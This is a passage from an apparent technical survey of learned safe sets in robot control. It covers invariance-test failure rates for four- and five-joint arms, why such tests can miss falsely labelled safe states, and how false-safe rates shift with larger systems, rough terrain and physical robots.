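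The exact set of states from which the arm can stop in time is control-invariant. To test the learned version, the researchers sampled 100,000 states near its boundary and used a numerical solver to look for controls that satisfied the invariance condition. The solver found none for 0.91% of the states when the arm used four joints and 0.72% when it used five.

They also tried looser conditions that can still keep the arm safe. One lets the arm leave the learned set if it can return within 45 steps without violating a constraint. The loosest requires that if the arm can reach the set in some number of steps, it can also reach it in a larger number, up to 45. A planner can then replace its route with a longer one before the arm arrives, so it always has a safe plan.

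| Condition | Four joints, failed | Five joints, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Control-invariant | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| May leave and return within 45 steps | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| Loosest condition | 0.02% | 0.071% |

With 100,000 samples, the sampling error in the 0.91% failure rate is only about 0.03 percentage points, but some failures could be false alarms because the solver may have missed a solution. The states also came from near the boundary, where violations are most likely, so the rate over the whole set is probably lower.

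A region can contain only safe states and still fail the invariance test, so a violation does not necessarily mean that a state was falsely labeled safe. For example, the region containing only the double-integrator state (0, 2) is safe but not invariant, because the system leaves that state immediately.

An invariance violation rate of 1% could also accompany a much higher false-safe rate, and this opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If a region inside the constraint set contains an unsafe state, every trajectory from that state must eventually leave the region, but only the last step before leaving violates invariance. In the crash example from Section 3, the discounted solution with γ = 0.99 labels a state safe if the crash is at least 19 steps away. If the longest delay is 60 steps, 42 states are falsely labeled safe, and a one-step test catches only one of them.

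The test also can't measure coverage. The set of all resting states passes it perfectly.

### What happened on larger systems

Hsu and colleagues give the best-known example of a method doing worse on a larger system. Their simulated lunar lander, with six state variables, had to reach a target region without touching the terrain or leaving the screen. The false-success rate was 20%, well above the rates for the steered cars in Section 6.

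The larger number of variables may well have contributed, but the lander also has different dynamics and an irregular obstacle. The rate doesn't show whether the labels or the policy got worse. Other comparisons between small and large systems have similar problems.

| Source | Smaller system | Larger system | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Steered cars, 3 variables: 6.6% and 7.9% false success | Lunar lander, 6 variables: 20% | Dynamics, obstacles, target |
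| *Contract2Reach* | Vertical drone, 3 variables: 0.06% false-safe | Quadrotor, 13 variables: 0.24%; publisher–subscriber, 40 variables: 3.04% | Network size, choice of training states, value estimates, horizon; the 40-variable task is to reach a target |
| Jang and Xiao | Steered car, 3 variables: no collisions in nine settings | Quadrotor in sparse rooms, 10 variables: 0.01% collisions | Dynamics, obstacles, penalty setting |
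| Lunardi and colleagues | Arm with four joints, 8 variables: 0.91% fail the invariance test | Arm with five joints, 10 variables: 0.72% | Twice the training data, longer time step, different obstacles |

In the last row, the larger system even has the lower failure rate. Doubling the training data may explain this. For Li and colleagues' learned games in Section 8, the measure also changed, from one based on a grid solution to one based on the policy's own runs.

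On the humanoid, Chen and colleagues' own method did far better than the discounted equation. It labelled only 0.21% of unsafe states safe on flat ground in simulation, but 6.5% on rough terrain. On rough terrain, the network also received 187 measurements of the ground's height, which raised the number of inputs from 123 to 310, but slopes and stairs are also harder to walk on. A network trained directly on the outcomes of whole runs also got worse, from 0.09% to 2.7%, so part of the increase probably came from the harder task.

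On the physical robot on flat ground, the share of unsafe states labelled safe rose to 20% for both the method and the network trained on outcomes. Because the two networks were trained so differently, their equations probably don't explain the matching rates. Noisy sensors and differences between the simulator and the robot are more likely causes, although the physical tests also used a different robot model and a different safety signal. The best setting of λ changed too. A version with λ = 0.5, which has an average lookahead of only two steps, had labelled 32% of unsafe states safe in simulation, but on the robot its rate was 18.8%, slightly better than the main version's. Choosing λ from the simulation results would therefore have led to the wrong setting. A low-dimensional benchmark wouldn't have helped, because it has no sensors and so can't reproduce sensor errors.

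*Contract2Reach* reports results for the publisher–subscriber system only with 39 subscribers, but the system would allow a cleaner test of the effect of dimension. Researchers could train the same network with one, four, 12 and 39 subscribers while keeping the equations, horizon and number of training states fixed. A grid solver could confirm the formula with one subscriber, and the formula would then supply the correct labels for the other versions.
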